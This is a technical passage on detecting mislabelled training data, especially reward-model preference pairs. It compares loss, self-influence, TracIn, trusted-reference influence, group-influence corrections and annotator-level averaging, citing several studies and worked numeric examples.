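Even where most labels are right, a high loss can come from a sincere minority preference instead of an error. It can also come from a correct label that is hard to learn. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, point out that early in training some of these labels have losses as high as those of wrong labels, so a cut-off on loss either discards them or lets errors through. They instead keep a label if the model's confidence in it tends to grow relative to every other class. This can save correct labels that the model learns slowly, but confidence would also grow in a wrong label that most similar examples share.

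Unusual examples are the other main source of false alarms. Kim and colleagues show an ImageNet picture with a wrong label next to an outlier, a picture unlike the rest of the data. The network had a high loss and a low margin on both. To explain why influence scores have the same problem, they write out TracIn for the last layer of a classifier. The score for examples i and j is

(yᵢ − pᵢ)ᵀ(yⱼ − pⱼ) × fᵢᵀfⱼ

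where y is the recorded label as a list of zeros and a one, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and f is the network's internal description of the example. If the model is confident and agrees with the label, y − p is close to zero. On an outlier, the model often spreads its probability over several classes, so y − p is large whatever the label is.

The same applies to preferences. On a strange pair, a reward model might give each response a probability of 0.5, so the slope has size 0.5 for either label. In a familiar group with 10% errors, the slope has size 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a wrong one. TracIn squares these numbers, so a correct label on the strange pair scores 25 times as high as a correct label in the familiar group, and about a third as high as a wrong label in that group.

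The influence function also gives rare examples higher scores because of the curvature, H. H is an average over all n training pairs, but only the m pairs in a group constrain that group's lead, so the self-influence values in the table above need multiplying by n/m. In a group of 1,000 pairs with 100 errors, each wrong label has a self-influence of 9n/1,000, or 0.009n. In a group of ten pairs with one error, each correct label has a self-influence of 0.11n/10, or 0.011n. The nine correct labels in the small group therefore rank above all 100 errors in the large one.

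*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence over loss for choosing which labels to audit, arguing that it has a better theoretical basis. In two-class logistic regression, self-influence differs from loss by giving more weight to rare examples. This can help because a rare example pulls the model towards its own label, which lowers its loss even if the label is wrong. The extra weight may be why self-influence beat loss in Koh and Liang's spam experiment. But it also means reviewers spend more time on unusual examples with correct labels.

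Studies have found that these scores flag unusual examples as well as wrong labels. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that the tenth of ImageNet pictures with the highest self-influence included both mislabelled pictures and cluttered ones with several objects. In the lowest tenth, the labelled object usually filled most of the picture. George and colleagues tested detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets and found that removing the least trusted examples usually made the classes more unequal, because the detectors removed more of the rarer class. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that methods for finding wrong labels have a real chance of failing on rare examples. In preference data, filtering could remove pairs in a less common language or on a specialised subject, where correct labels are hardest to replace.

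Kim and colleagues reduce these false alarms by comparing content and labels separately. When two pictures are similar according to the network, their relation is positive if their labels match and negative if their labels differ. Dissimilar pictures have a relation near zero. A mislabeled picture therefore has many negative relations, while an outlier's relations are almost all near zero. The algorithm then looks for a small set of suspect pictures whose labels conflict as much as possible with those of all the others.

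The test used ImageNet data in which 8% of the labels were wrong. Each wrong label was another network's second choice, so it was a plausible mistake.

| Score | Average precision | Correct labels to read through to catch 95% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.42 | 72.4% |
| TracIn | 0.42 | 47.9% |
| Margin | 0.48 | 60.8% |
| Relation graph | 0.53 | 30.5% |

(Loss and margin differ here because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. On preference pairs they would give the same ranking.)

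The relation graph cuts wasted reading by more than half compared with loss, but it still has the reversal when more than half the labels in a group of similar pairs are wrong. If a share ρ of the group's labels are wrong, each wrong label conflicts with the 1 − ρ that are correct, and each correct label conflicts with the ρ that are wrong. Correct labels therefore have more conflicts once ρ exceeds one half. The algorithm also penalizes large sets of suspects, on the assumption that errors are few, so it would tend to flag the correct minority as suspects.

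### What normalising the scores changes

Since large gradients cause many of the false alarms, several researchers have tried dividing out the gradients' size. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, wanted to explain a model's predictions by showing users the training examples behind them. Ordinary influence functions kept returning the same examples, many of which were outliers or had wrong labels. For 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the most helpful training examples came from a set of only 2,704, and the model gave those examples' labels an average probability of 0.17.

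RelatIF divides an example's influence on a prediction by a measure of how much the example changes the model overall. One version divides by the size of the change in the parameters, and the other by the square root of self-influence. With the second version, the set grew to 8,776 examples with an average probability of 0.94. These examples make better explanations, but the method selects them by passing over the high-loss examples that an error detector is meant to find.

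Applying RelatIF to self-influence by dividing it by its own square root leaves the ranking unchanged, because the result is just that square root. Dividing by the size of the change in the parameters instead removes the bonus for rarity. In the group of identical pairs, the score is then the size of the slope, which is 1 − ρ for a wrong label and ρ for a correct one, so correct labels still rank above wrong ones when ρ exceeds one half.

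*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides an example's self-influence by the sum of the scores of its top-ranked training examples, using the top ten for one of its image models. The ratio measures how much the example depends on itself compared with the training examples that support it most. If ten or more identical pairs have the same label, they influence each other equally and each gets a score of one tenth, whether the label is right or wrong. An error that annotators make more than a few times on the same kind of pair would look normal even if most labels on similar pairs were correct.

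In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) divide every gradient by its length, keeping only its direction. TracIn then gives every example the same self-influence, since any direction matches itself perfectly. The method is therefore useful only for comparing different examples, where it solves a problem they call the low-loss penalty. They prove that, for losses like that of a reward model, a lower loss means a smaller slope with respect to the model's output, which tends to shrink ordinary influence scores. Similar examples lower each other's loss, so these scores can miss a whole group of them, even if the group strongly affects the model.

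Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The resulting networks classified every new zero as an airplane. Because the training zeros reinforced each other, their typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and a ranking by loss would have put them near the bottom. When Hammoudeh and Lowd started from a new zero and looked for the training examples that had influenced its classification, none of the ordinary influence scores reliably put the training zeros in the top five. The normalised scores did, with up to 25 times the area under the precision-recall curve. To use this method on a shared error, a developer first needs an example that they know the model gets wrong.

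## Scores measured against trusted labels

Loss and self-influence fail where most of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, because the model learns to predict the wrong labels and they no longer stand out. Koh and Liang used self-influence in their spam test only because they assumed they had no test data to measure against. A developer who has a trusted reference set, a small set of pairs with checked labels, can instead look for the training labels that raise the model's loss on those pairs. If the set includes egg questions labelled in favour of the short, correct answer, this search should find training labels that favour the long, wrong one.

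### How the reference labels set the sign

Take again a group of pairs that the reward model treats as exactly alike. Response A is better in all of them, a share ρ of the training labels are wrong, and training makes the model's probability for A equal to 1 − ρ. Now suppose that the reference pairs come from the same group and that a share τ of their labels are wrong in the same way. The slope of the average reference loss with respect to A's lead is

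(1 − ρ) − (1 − τ) = τ − ρ

The influence formula multiplies this slope by the slope g of the training label's own loss, divides by the curvature and reverses the sign:

influence = (ρ − τ) × g / (ρ(1 − ρ))

Since g is 1 − ρ for a wrong label and −ρ for a correct one, this gives

wrong label: (ρ − τ)/ρ

correct label: −(ρ − τ)/(1 − ρ)

If the references are clean, τ is zero. A wrong label then scores +1 and a correct one scores −ρ/(1 − ρ), so the signs are right even when most of the training labels are wrong. The table shows the effect of less reliable references when 80% of the training labels are wrong.

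| Wrong labels among the references (τ) | Influence of a wrong training label | Influence of a correct training label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.00 | −4.00 |
| 40% | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.13 | +0.50 |

The references have to be better than the training labels, but they don't have to be perfect. The third row shows what happens when a developer sets aside part of the same dataset as a reference set. The model already fits those labels as well as it can, so no training label looks harmful. In the last row, the references are worse than the training data, and the method flags the correct labels. It finds labels that pull the model away from the references, but it can't determine whether the labels or the references are right.

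Chance also matters in a small reference set. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of a certain kind of pair and the people who check the references mislabel 10%. If the set has ten such pairs, there is a 19% chance that exactly two are mislabeled, which removes the signal, and a 7% chance that three or more are, which reverses it.

A real dataset contains many kinds of pair, so each group's scores must be multiplied by its share of the references divided by its share of the training pairs. If the references are representative, this factor is 1 and wrong labels score +1 in rare and common groups alike, which removes the extra weight that self-influence gives to rare examples. If a group has no references, all its labels score zero. In the earlier example with 900 ordinary pairs and 100 misleading ones, if the references came only from the ordinary pairs, the 90 wrong labels and ten correct labels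 in the misleading group would all score zero, and a reviewer who checked only positive scores would miss all 90 errors.

TracIn leaves out the curvature, so its scores keep their signs but change in size. With clean references, a wrong label scores ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.25 when half of the labels are wrong and 0.09 when 90% are. An error that nearly everyone makes therefore gets a low positive score, which noise from other parts of the model could easily hide.

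### One correct total as a reference

*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) tests the method at error rates where self-influence should fail. The researchers trained a logistic regression to decide whether two bibliographic records describe the same publication, then changed between 30% and 70% of the "match" labels to "no match". Their only reference was the correct number of matches in another set of records. The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so they replaced the reference loss with a smooth version of the model's count.

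With half of the match labels changed, this ranking scored 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Ranking by loss scored 0.35 and ranking by self-influence scored 0.30, in line with the earlier calculation for an error rate of 50%. However, the test was favourable because every error lowered the count.

The method did much worse when the researchers imitated a careless labelling rule. When they marked every email containing "deal" as spam, the ranking scored 0.40. When they used "http" instead, it scored 0.12, perhaps because most of those emails were already spam and the rule changed only about 3% of all labels. Loss and self-influence did worse still, with at most 0.17 and 0.05.

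The method can work with only a rough total. In a test on handwritten digits, researchers gave it the wrong count of ones, and its ranking was still fairly good as long as that count differed from the model's in the right direction. When the count differed in the wrong direction, the method searched for labels with the opposite effect and did poorly.

### Soccer clubs and drug doses

*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) studied a real annotation mistake. The task was to label names in text as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. In CoNLL, a widely used collection of Reuters news stories, annotators often labelled the city in a soccer club's name as a place, although the club is an organisation. Models trained on these stories can make the same mistake with "Manchester United".

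A story contains many labels, so the researchers developed segment influence, which estimates how one word's label affects the prediction for another word. The usual version, which they call instance influence, treats each document as a unit. On a small linear model, segment influence correlated at 0.89 with the changes they measured by removing labels and retraining.

They first looked for annotation errors that other researchers had already found in CoNLL, using ten corrected documents as references. Influence found the faulty documents efficiently, but so did simpler methods such as average loss per word. Jain and colleagues suspected that the overall result hid a difference between random and systematic errors, so they set up a second test to separate the two:

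1. They started from a corrected version of CoNLL.
2. In 20 of the 105 training documents about soccer, they changed the labels of city names in organisations' names back to "place".
3. In 100 other documents, they gave every name a random label.
4. They measured influence on ten soccer documents from outside the training set.

Influence did slightly worse than the simpler methods on the random errors but much better on the soccer errors, where instance influence did almost as well as segment influence.

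The references gave the influence method an advantage because they also narrowed the search to soccer. Someone who read only the 105 soccer documents would have found all 20 faulty ones, about one in five. The 100 randomly damaged documents probably also filled the top of the loss ranking and pushed the soccer documents down. Even so, the city labels are a good example of a mistake that looks normal. Only a fifth of the soccer documents had them, but city names in other news usually do refer to places, so the training data gave plenty of support for the wrong label.

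The second case used abstracts of clinical trials. Crowdworkers labelled the treatments in the training abstracts, and medical professionals labelled those in the test abstracts. The crowdworkers sometimes included the dose, while the professionals left it out. For each dose that the model wrongly included, Jain and colleagues looked up the training example that most supported the professionals' label and the one that most opposed it. They counted a success if the first example's label left a dose out and the second's included one, since a person comparing the two would see what had gone wrong.

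| Method | Cases in which the two examples showed the conflict |
|---|---|
| Instance influence | 35.4% |
| Segment influence | 97.9% |
| Most similar words with the same and the opposite label | 87.5% |

(These percentages fit a test of 48 cases, which would make the gap between the last two methods five cases.)

Instance influence did badly here because it combines the effects of all the labels in an abstract, and most of those labels have nothing to do with doses. Preference data has a similar problem that is harder to solve. Each label covers two whole responses, so a high influence score doesn't show whether length, flattery or a factual error was responsible.

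It is also debatable whether the crowdworkers were wrong. "Aspirin, 100 mg a day" is a sensible description of a treatment. Including the dose counts as an error only because the professionals, who supplied the references, followed a different convention.

### Errors tied to a class, a word or a group of people

Jørgensen and colleagues say they study labelling bias, in which some subgroups have more wrong labels than others. Their method caught almost 90% of the nines relabelled as fours. Those were a random fifth of the nines, so loss or self-influence should also have worked well, but the paper doesn't compare influence with either.

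For one image of a nine that the model misclassified, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and some of the others were scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned the X-rays well enough, and that computing the curvature only for the network's last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

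Using only misclassified test images as references, as they did, focuses on examples where the model needs correcting, but it also increases the share of references with wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 reference pairs have wrong labels and the reward model is right on 95% of pairs. It will disagree with about 49 of the correct labels and 19 of the wrong ones. If only those pairs are used as references, 28% of them will have wrong labels instead of 2%.

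In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) also started from misclassified test examples, but they introduced label errors that depended on content. In a set of film reviews, they picked a word that appeared in 10% of the reviews and marked all of those reviews as negative. In census data, they picked a demographic group that made up 10% of the population and marked everyone in it as having a high income.

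Their tool, PSI, doesn't use gradients of a reference loss. They explain why with an example in which a script has labelled all five cars in a training set as animals. The classifier then takes a new car for an animal, and correcting any one of the five labels makes no difference, because the other four still outvote it. PSI therefore imagines many versions of the dataset with different labels and counts how often changing one particular label would change the prediction. (An influence function avoids this difficulty in another way, by measuring the loss, which moves a little with every label even when the prediction stays the same.)

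| Data and errors | Accuracy with logistic regression | Accuracy with decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, errors tied to a word | 58% | 100% |
| Incomes, errors tied to a demographic group | 70% | 100% |
| Two well-separated clusters, random errors | 93% | 38% |
| Concentric clusters, random errors | 11% | 18% |

Accuracy here seems to mean the share of flagged labels that were wrong, although the paper also describes it as the share of errors found. Picking labels at random would give 10%. Decision trees probably did well on the first two rows because they divide the data into regions, and only training examples in the same region affect a prediction. Logistic regression fits one boundary to all the data, so each label has a small effect on every prediction.

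The table doesn't show that systematic errors are easier to find, since the random errors were in different, artificial datasets. Logistic regression was wrong on 47% of the concentric data before anyone added errors. On the film reviews, adding 18 misclassified examples as references raised precision from 45% to 54%.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, simulated a more human kind of mistake, that of an annotator with poor eyesight. They blurred 400 pictures of digits and had a neural network label the blurred versions, which produced 133 wrong labels. They then trained the model under test on the sharp pictures with the network's labels. With 160 trusted pictures as references, influence was good at finding the errors but less good at suggesting the right digit.

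### When the model treats right and wrong labels alike

In all these cases, influence can separate a wrong label from a correct one only if the model treats the two examples differently. For example, a reward model may have learned only how much credit to give for length. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 training pairs. Annotators label those 60 correctly but wrongly pick the longer response in 20 of the other 40. The longer response then wins 80% of the training pairs, but only 60% of the pairs in a clean, representative reference set.

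The formula then gives an influence of +0.25 to every label that favors the longer response and −1 to every label that favors the shorter one. All 20 errors have a positive score, but so do the 60 pairs in which the longer response was better. Only 25% of the flagged labels are therefore errors, barely better than the 20% from picking at random, and the AUC is 0.63. The references show the direction of the bias but not which labels it affected. A real reward model also learns something about accuracy and should do better, but the less it learns about accuracy, the closer it comes to flagging every label that favors the longer response.

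Averaging over references can also hide errors, because a wrong label may raise the loss on some reference examples and lower it on others. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared four ways of combining TracIn scores on image and tabular data with 10% errors. Summing influence over a clean validation set did worst, which they attribute to these opposing effects cancelling out. Their use of the sign may also have contributed, because a positive value in their formula means that a training example helps, yet they treat the highest sums as the most suspicious.

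Self-influence did best in the test with uniform noise. It did much worse when the errors fell in a single class, but that test also had fewer errors, and Myrtakis and colleagues found that a lower error rate by itself reduced the method's score.

One remedy is to measure a training example's influence on each class of reference examples separately and keep the most harmful result. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this after observing that correctly labelled examples nearly always help others of the same class, while their effect on other classes is small and as likely to be good as bad. A mislabelled example should do the most damage to its true class, so the method can detect it without anyone knowing that class in advance.

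The class-based score was more accurate than ordinary influence on random errors in three text and code datasets and in CoNLL, with 50 references per class. Only the version that normalises the length of both gradients didn't improve. Using anywhere from 10 to 1,000 references per class made no significant difference. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues didn't test the score on systematic errors, and in the comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues it was no better than self-influence.

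Preference pairs have no natural classes, because "A" and "B" are only positions. Part of the theory also fails with two classes. According to the paper's formulas, the label part of the influence is C − 1 times as strong within a class as between classes, where C is the number of classes, so with two classes the strengths are equal. Dividing the references by content instead, into pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is, would help only if the model could already distinguish the two kinds of pair. In the model that uses only length, every training label harms one of the two groups, so the more harmful of the two results is +1 for every label.

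A model can also disagree with trusted labels when no training label is wrong. Zhang, Zhu and Wright give three examples: the model is too simple to fit the truth, the references come from a region with little training data, or the model has overfitted noisy but honest labels. A method that looks for label errors will still flag pairs in these cases, and all of them will be false alarms. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the flagged pairs, the next thing to check is the model or the data coverage.

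### Measuring a difference between groups

A developer may know that a model treats some group badly without knowing which labels are responsible. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, put a measure of performance on one group, D, in place of the reference loss:

influence on D = −∇D(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The score used most was calibration error, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose that, for a group of identical preference pairs, the model gives A a probability of 1 − ρ and the reference labels favour A in a share 1 − τ. The calibration error is then the difference between ρ and τ. If the reference labels have the same bias as the training labels, the model looks perfectly calibrated.

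In tests on census, credit and comment data, the top 50 labels in this ranking contained 10 to 40% more errors than the top 50 from other methods. Ranking by loss did poorly, possibly because the models had memorised the wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues then reversed the top-ranked fifth of the labels and trained for one more pass. This improved calibration for every group, most of all the smallest.

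The errors were uniform flips of 10 to 30% of the training labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find labels that are biased against one group. In a separate test, the researchers flipped labels in the data used to measure calibration. On one income dataset, flipping 10% of those labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The effect was largest for minority groups, which usually have the fewest accurate reference labels.

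For preference data, one could measure the difference in a reward model's accuracy between English and Swahili prompts, or between pairs where the better response is long and pairs where it is short. Both measurements require someone to think of the comparison first.

### Who can supply the references

Trusted labels can be correct and still fail to reveal a bias. Zhang, Zhu and Wright illustrate this with imaginary hiring records from the world of Harry Potter, where the ministry has rejected well-educated applicants without magical parents. Someone who doesn't suspect this prejudice could easily choose two trusted cases, an educated applicant from a magical family who deserves the job and an uneducated one who doesn't. Both labels would be correct, but they would agree with the biased records and so wouldn't reveal the problem.

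Coverage matters within a biased region too. In another example from the DUTI paper, the training data followed a wave with one of its peaks turned upside down, and three correct references lay on one side of that peak. Influence flagged only the points near the references and missed half of the errors. DUTI, the paper's method, searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model predict the reference labels, and it found errors across the whole peak. But it retrains the model at every step and could handle only a few thousand examples.

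Picking references at random avoids the need to guess the bias, if there are enough of them. If a kind of misleading pair makes up 5% of a dataset, 50 random references will miss it 8% of the time. If it makes up 1%, they will miss it 61% of the time, and it takes about 300 references to have a 95% chance of including at least one such pair. References chosen to test a suspected bias need fewer labels but can only test for that bias. Jain and colleagues chose references this way in the soccer experiment, where they imagined a user who had already seen the model mistake clubs for places. They warn that a search that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none.

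The person who checks the references must also be free of the bias, or at least less prone to it than the annotators. If a careful colleague also trusts confident prose, τ may be close to ρ no matter how long they spend on each pair. Changing the checking procedure will often help more than finding a different checker. For example, an annotator with a kitchen timer can get the egg question right without being unusually resistant to flattery.

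No such check exists for tone, length or taste, so references for these qualities reflect a decision about what counts as correct. Zhang, Zhu and Wright made such a decision in a test on 340 German loan records, where earlier research had suggested a bias against applicants aged 25 or under. To decide which records were wrong, they trained a classifier on older applicants and treated its answers as the truth, which made 96 of the records errors. This assumes that a young applicant should get the same decision as an older one with the same record. Many people would accept that assumption, but the data can't establish it. Likewise, if a developer's references penalise compliments, influence scores will flag the labels of annotators who sincerely like compliments.

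## Errors shared by many labels

An influence score measures the effect of a single label, so it is poor at detecting a mistake that many annotators make. If 80 labels favour the long, flattering answer about the egg, correcting one of them changes very little, because the reward model still learns the mistake from the other 79. Statisticians call this masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces discussions of masking back to 1974. A 1980 textbook recommended removing one outlier, refitting the model and looking for outliers again.

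### Removing 70 wrong labels from 100 pairs

Suppose a reward model treats 100 pairs as identical. Response A is better in all of them, but 80 of the labels favour B. Training sets A's reward lead over B to the log-odds of the labels, log(20/80) = −1.39, so the model prefers the worse response. If a developer removed 70 of the wrong labels, 20 correct labels and 10 wrong ones would remain, and retraining would raise A's lead to log(20/10) = +0.69.

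Influence functions estimate, to first order, that removing a label shifts the lead by the slope of that label's loss divided by the total curvature. Each label contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the curvature, or 16 for all 100, and a wrong label has a slope of 0.2. Removing one wrong label should therefore raise the lead by 0.2/16 = 0.0125, which is very close to the 0.0126 found by retraining without it. But adding up 70 such estimates gives a shift of only 0.875 and a lead of −0.51, which wrongly predicts that the model would still prefer B.

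The sum fails because it uses the slope and curvature of the original model throughout. As wrong labels are removed, fewer labels remain, and each remaining wrong label has more influence on the lead. The last of the 70 removals raises the lead by 0.095, nearly eight times as much as the first. Removing all 80 wrong labels would leave only correct ones, yet the sum predicts a shift of exactly 1, to −0.39. It predicts the same shift from removing every wrong label whatever the local error rate, so if more than 73% of the labels are wrong, it never predicts that the model's preference will reverse.

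The ranking of the labels is still correct, since removing a wrong label raises A's lead by 0.0125 and removing a correct one lowers it by 0.05. A developer with trusted references would therefore find the 80 wrong labels, but might decide they were not worth correcting because removing each one changes A's lead so little.

### How well the sum works on real groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the sum on groups chosen to make it fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built up to 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The examples in a group usually had something in common, such as a feature value, a class or a strong influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the actual effect with the predicted one.

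The sum ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but it usually underestimated the size of their effects, often by a lot. The high correlations may be partly due to the hundredfold range of group sizes, since removing a quarter of a dataset usually has a larger effect than removing a four-hundredth of it. Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which the predicted and actual effects were unrelated or had opposite signs, and they say they don't know why the predictions track the actual effects so much better on real data.

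They also derived a correction for removing identical copies of an example. It divides the summed influence by the share of the curvature in that direction that remains after the removal. This share is small if the group supplied most of the evidence there. In the example above, removing 70 labels leaves 30% of the curvature, so the predicted shift becomes 0.875/0.3 = 2.92. The correction is equivalent to one Newton step, a standard optimisation step that uses the curvature of the remaining data.

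*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a term to influence functions for how the members of a group interact. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the term raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects by over 55% when half of the training data was removed. For groups from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15%, even when the groups were small. In a network with two hidden layers, however, the predictions did not correlate significantly with the actual effects, with or without the term. Reward models are much larger networks, so the term may not help with them.

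Another approach makes each score more accurate but still adds the scores up. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) takes a separate Newton step for each example. In the paper's tests on images, text and audio, this removed most of the underestimation for groups of up to 5% of the data. It works best when a dataset has many features and few examples, because a single example can then account for much of the curvature in some direction. With 100 similar pairs, each label accounts for only 1% of that curvature, so rescaling changes almost nothing.

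| Method | Predicted lead for A without 70 wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Sum of influences | −0.51 |
| Sum of rescaled influences | −0.50 |
| One Newton step for the whole group | +1.53 |
| Retraining | +0.69 |

(Basu and colleagues' formula also gives +1.53 if the 100 pairs are the entire training set.) The Newton step overshoots, but it correctly predicts that the model would come to prefer A.

### Finding the group in the first place

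These corrections require someone to specify the group first. Finding the group is much harder, because 15,000 labels have far too many subsets to check. The usual shortcut is to score each example once and take those with the highest scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even in linear regression and even if every individual score is exact, and describes two ways it can happen.

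One is amplification, in which a group's effect is larger than the sum of its members' effects. For c identical copies of an example, the ratio between removing all of them and removing one is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where h is the leverage of one copy, a measure of how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one. A ranking of single examples would put these copies below an isolated outlier with twice their individual effect, although together they matter far more. The other is cancellation, in which two examples each have a large effect alone but a smaller effect together than the stronger one has by itself.

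Huang and colleagues looked for such failures in data without an adversary. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward trend and ten more lay far off to one side, which made the fitted slope positive (0.52). Removing those ten brought it back to −0.99. When the additive methods chose ten points to remove, they picked some from each group, and the slope stayed positive. In measurements of two genes in mouse brain cells, removing 172 of 65,539 points reversed the sign of the association, but removing 656 points chosen by the additive methods did not.

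A greedy procedure found the right points in both cases. It removes the top-ranked example, refits the model and rescores the remaining examples. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the exact version of this procedure failed. Hu and colleagues found that a similar procedure beat scoring the examples only once in regression, classification and a small neural network, but they also proved that it can fail under amplification. If an isolated outlier has the largest individual effect, the procedure removes it first and can't restore it later.

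Greedy removal is also slow. It took about 75 seconds on a linear regression with 75,000 examples, compared with 0.05 seconds for one-off scoring. For a reward model trained on 15,000 pairs, removing 1% of the labels this way would take 150 training runs.

Refitting helps only if the initial scores rank wrong labels as more suspicious than correct ones. In the group of 100 pairs, a developer without trusted references who ranked labels by loss or self-influence would remove a correct label first. That would raise the group's error rate and make the remaining correct labels look more suspicious. After 20 rounds of removal and refitting, the group would contain only wrong labels.

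Even a few labels can have a large effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to votes from Chatbot Arena and finds that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changes which chatbot comes first. In both votes, a much weaker model had beaten one of the two versions of GPT-4 competing for first place. The voters may have had good reasons. A search for influential subsets finds the labels a conclusion depends on, but somebody still has to read them to decide whether they are wrong.

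The top of a ranking can also be repetitive. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) trained small networks on between 500 and 5,000 examples with the best first-order influence scores. These networks did worse than networks trained on random selections because the chosen examples left out entire classes. A reviewer with time for 100 preference pairs might likewise receive 100 pairs with the same mistake. Grouping the flagged pairs by content and reading a few from each group would cover more kinds of error.

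### Averaging scores over an annotator's labels

Grouping labels can also make errors easier to find. The score for a single label is noisy, but averaging the scores of many labels that have something in common, such as the person who supplied them, removes much of the noise.

If wrong labels score one standard deviation higher than correct ones on average, and both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, then detecting errors one label at a time gives an AUC of only 0.76. If an annotator gets 10% of 400 labels wrong, their average score is 0.1 standard deviations above that of an annotator who makes no mistakes. The standard error of the average is 1/√400 = 0.05 standard deviations, so the difference is about two standard errors, even though most of the 40 wrong labels are hard to identify individually.

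This calculation assumes that the noise in each label's score is independent. That is probably not quite true, because all the scores come from the same model and the same references, and one annotator may have labelled a whole batch of similar prompts. If every pair of the annotator's scores has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the annotator's deviation is less than one standard error. More labels would then help little, because the standard error can't fall below 0.1. A developer can get a more realistic estimate by resampling whole batches or topics instead of single labels, and by comparing annotators who worked on similar pairs.

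Testing many annotators also means that some will be flagged by chance. Among 100 annotators who make no mistakes, two or three will be at least two standard errors above the mean. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of wrongly flagging anyone at 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of annotators, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. An annotator who is wrong 10% of the time would need nearly 1,100 labels to reach that threshold on average. With 400 labels, an annotator would have to be wrong about 16% of the time. A looser threshold makes more sense if a flag only leads someone to recheck a few labels.

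### What an annotator's average measures

Koh and colleagues applied group influence to 380 crowdworkers who had written sentence pairs for MultiNLI, a language dataset with 392,702 training examples. They added up the influence of each worker's examples on the test loss, then retrained the model without each worker in turn. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples that a worker contributed didn't predict that worker's influence. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the most prolific worker, with 35,000 examples, helped or hurt the model.)

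In the other case study, the labels came from simple automatic rules instead of people. A rule's total influence depended on how many examples it labelled, not on how often it was right. Each rule could give only one of the two labels, so removing one that labelled many examples changed the balance between the classes. Averaging a rule's influence over its examples, instead of adding it up, prevents the number of labels from dominating, but the average still doesn't measure accuracy.

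If a model is trained without regularisation to the minimum of its loss, the gradients of the individual losses sum to zero, and so do the influence scores. Some annotators will therefore have positive average scores even if everyone is careful, so an annotator's average is meaningful only when compared with other annotators' averages.

In the earlier dataset, 20% of pairs contain a flattering wrong answer that nine of the ten annotators always choose and the tenth never does. Everyone is wrong on 10% of the other pairs. If the model learns each kind of pair separately, the averages are as follows.

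| | Each biased annotator | The careful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are wrong | 28% | 8% |
| Average loss | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Average influence, clean and representative references | +0.2 | −1.8 |

The careful annotator looks by far the worst without references and by far the best with clean ones. But if all ten annotators chose the flattering answer 90% of the time, each would have an average influence of zero, even with perfect references, because no annotator would be worse than any other. To find an error that everyone shares, a developer needs to group labels by what they favour, for example by averaging influence over all the labels for the more flattering response, so they must already suspect flattery.

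An average can also hide differences within one person's work. An annotator who is weak on cooking and strong on law may have harmful cooking labels and helpful legal ones whose effects cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure this variation in *Groups Don't Move as One* and divide a group into clusters whose members have similar effects. They find that groups with more variation tend to have larger errors in their summed influence. But low variation doesn't guarantee a small error. In the example of 100 alike pairs, the 70 wrong labels had identical scores, and their sum was still badly wrong.

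### Comparison with estimating reliability directly

Averaged influence needs only one label per pair, unlike Dawid and Skene's method and Crowd-BT, but it does require a code for each annotator and a trusted reference set. It also gives more weight to mistakes that affect the references. Min and colleagues use a similar comparison with trusted labels to correct the labelling strategy of a simulated non-expert.

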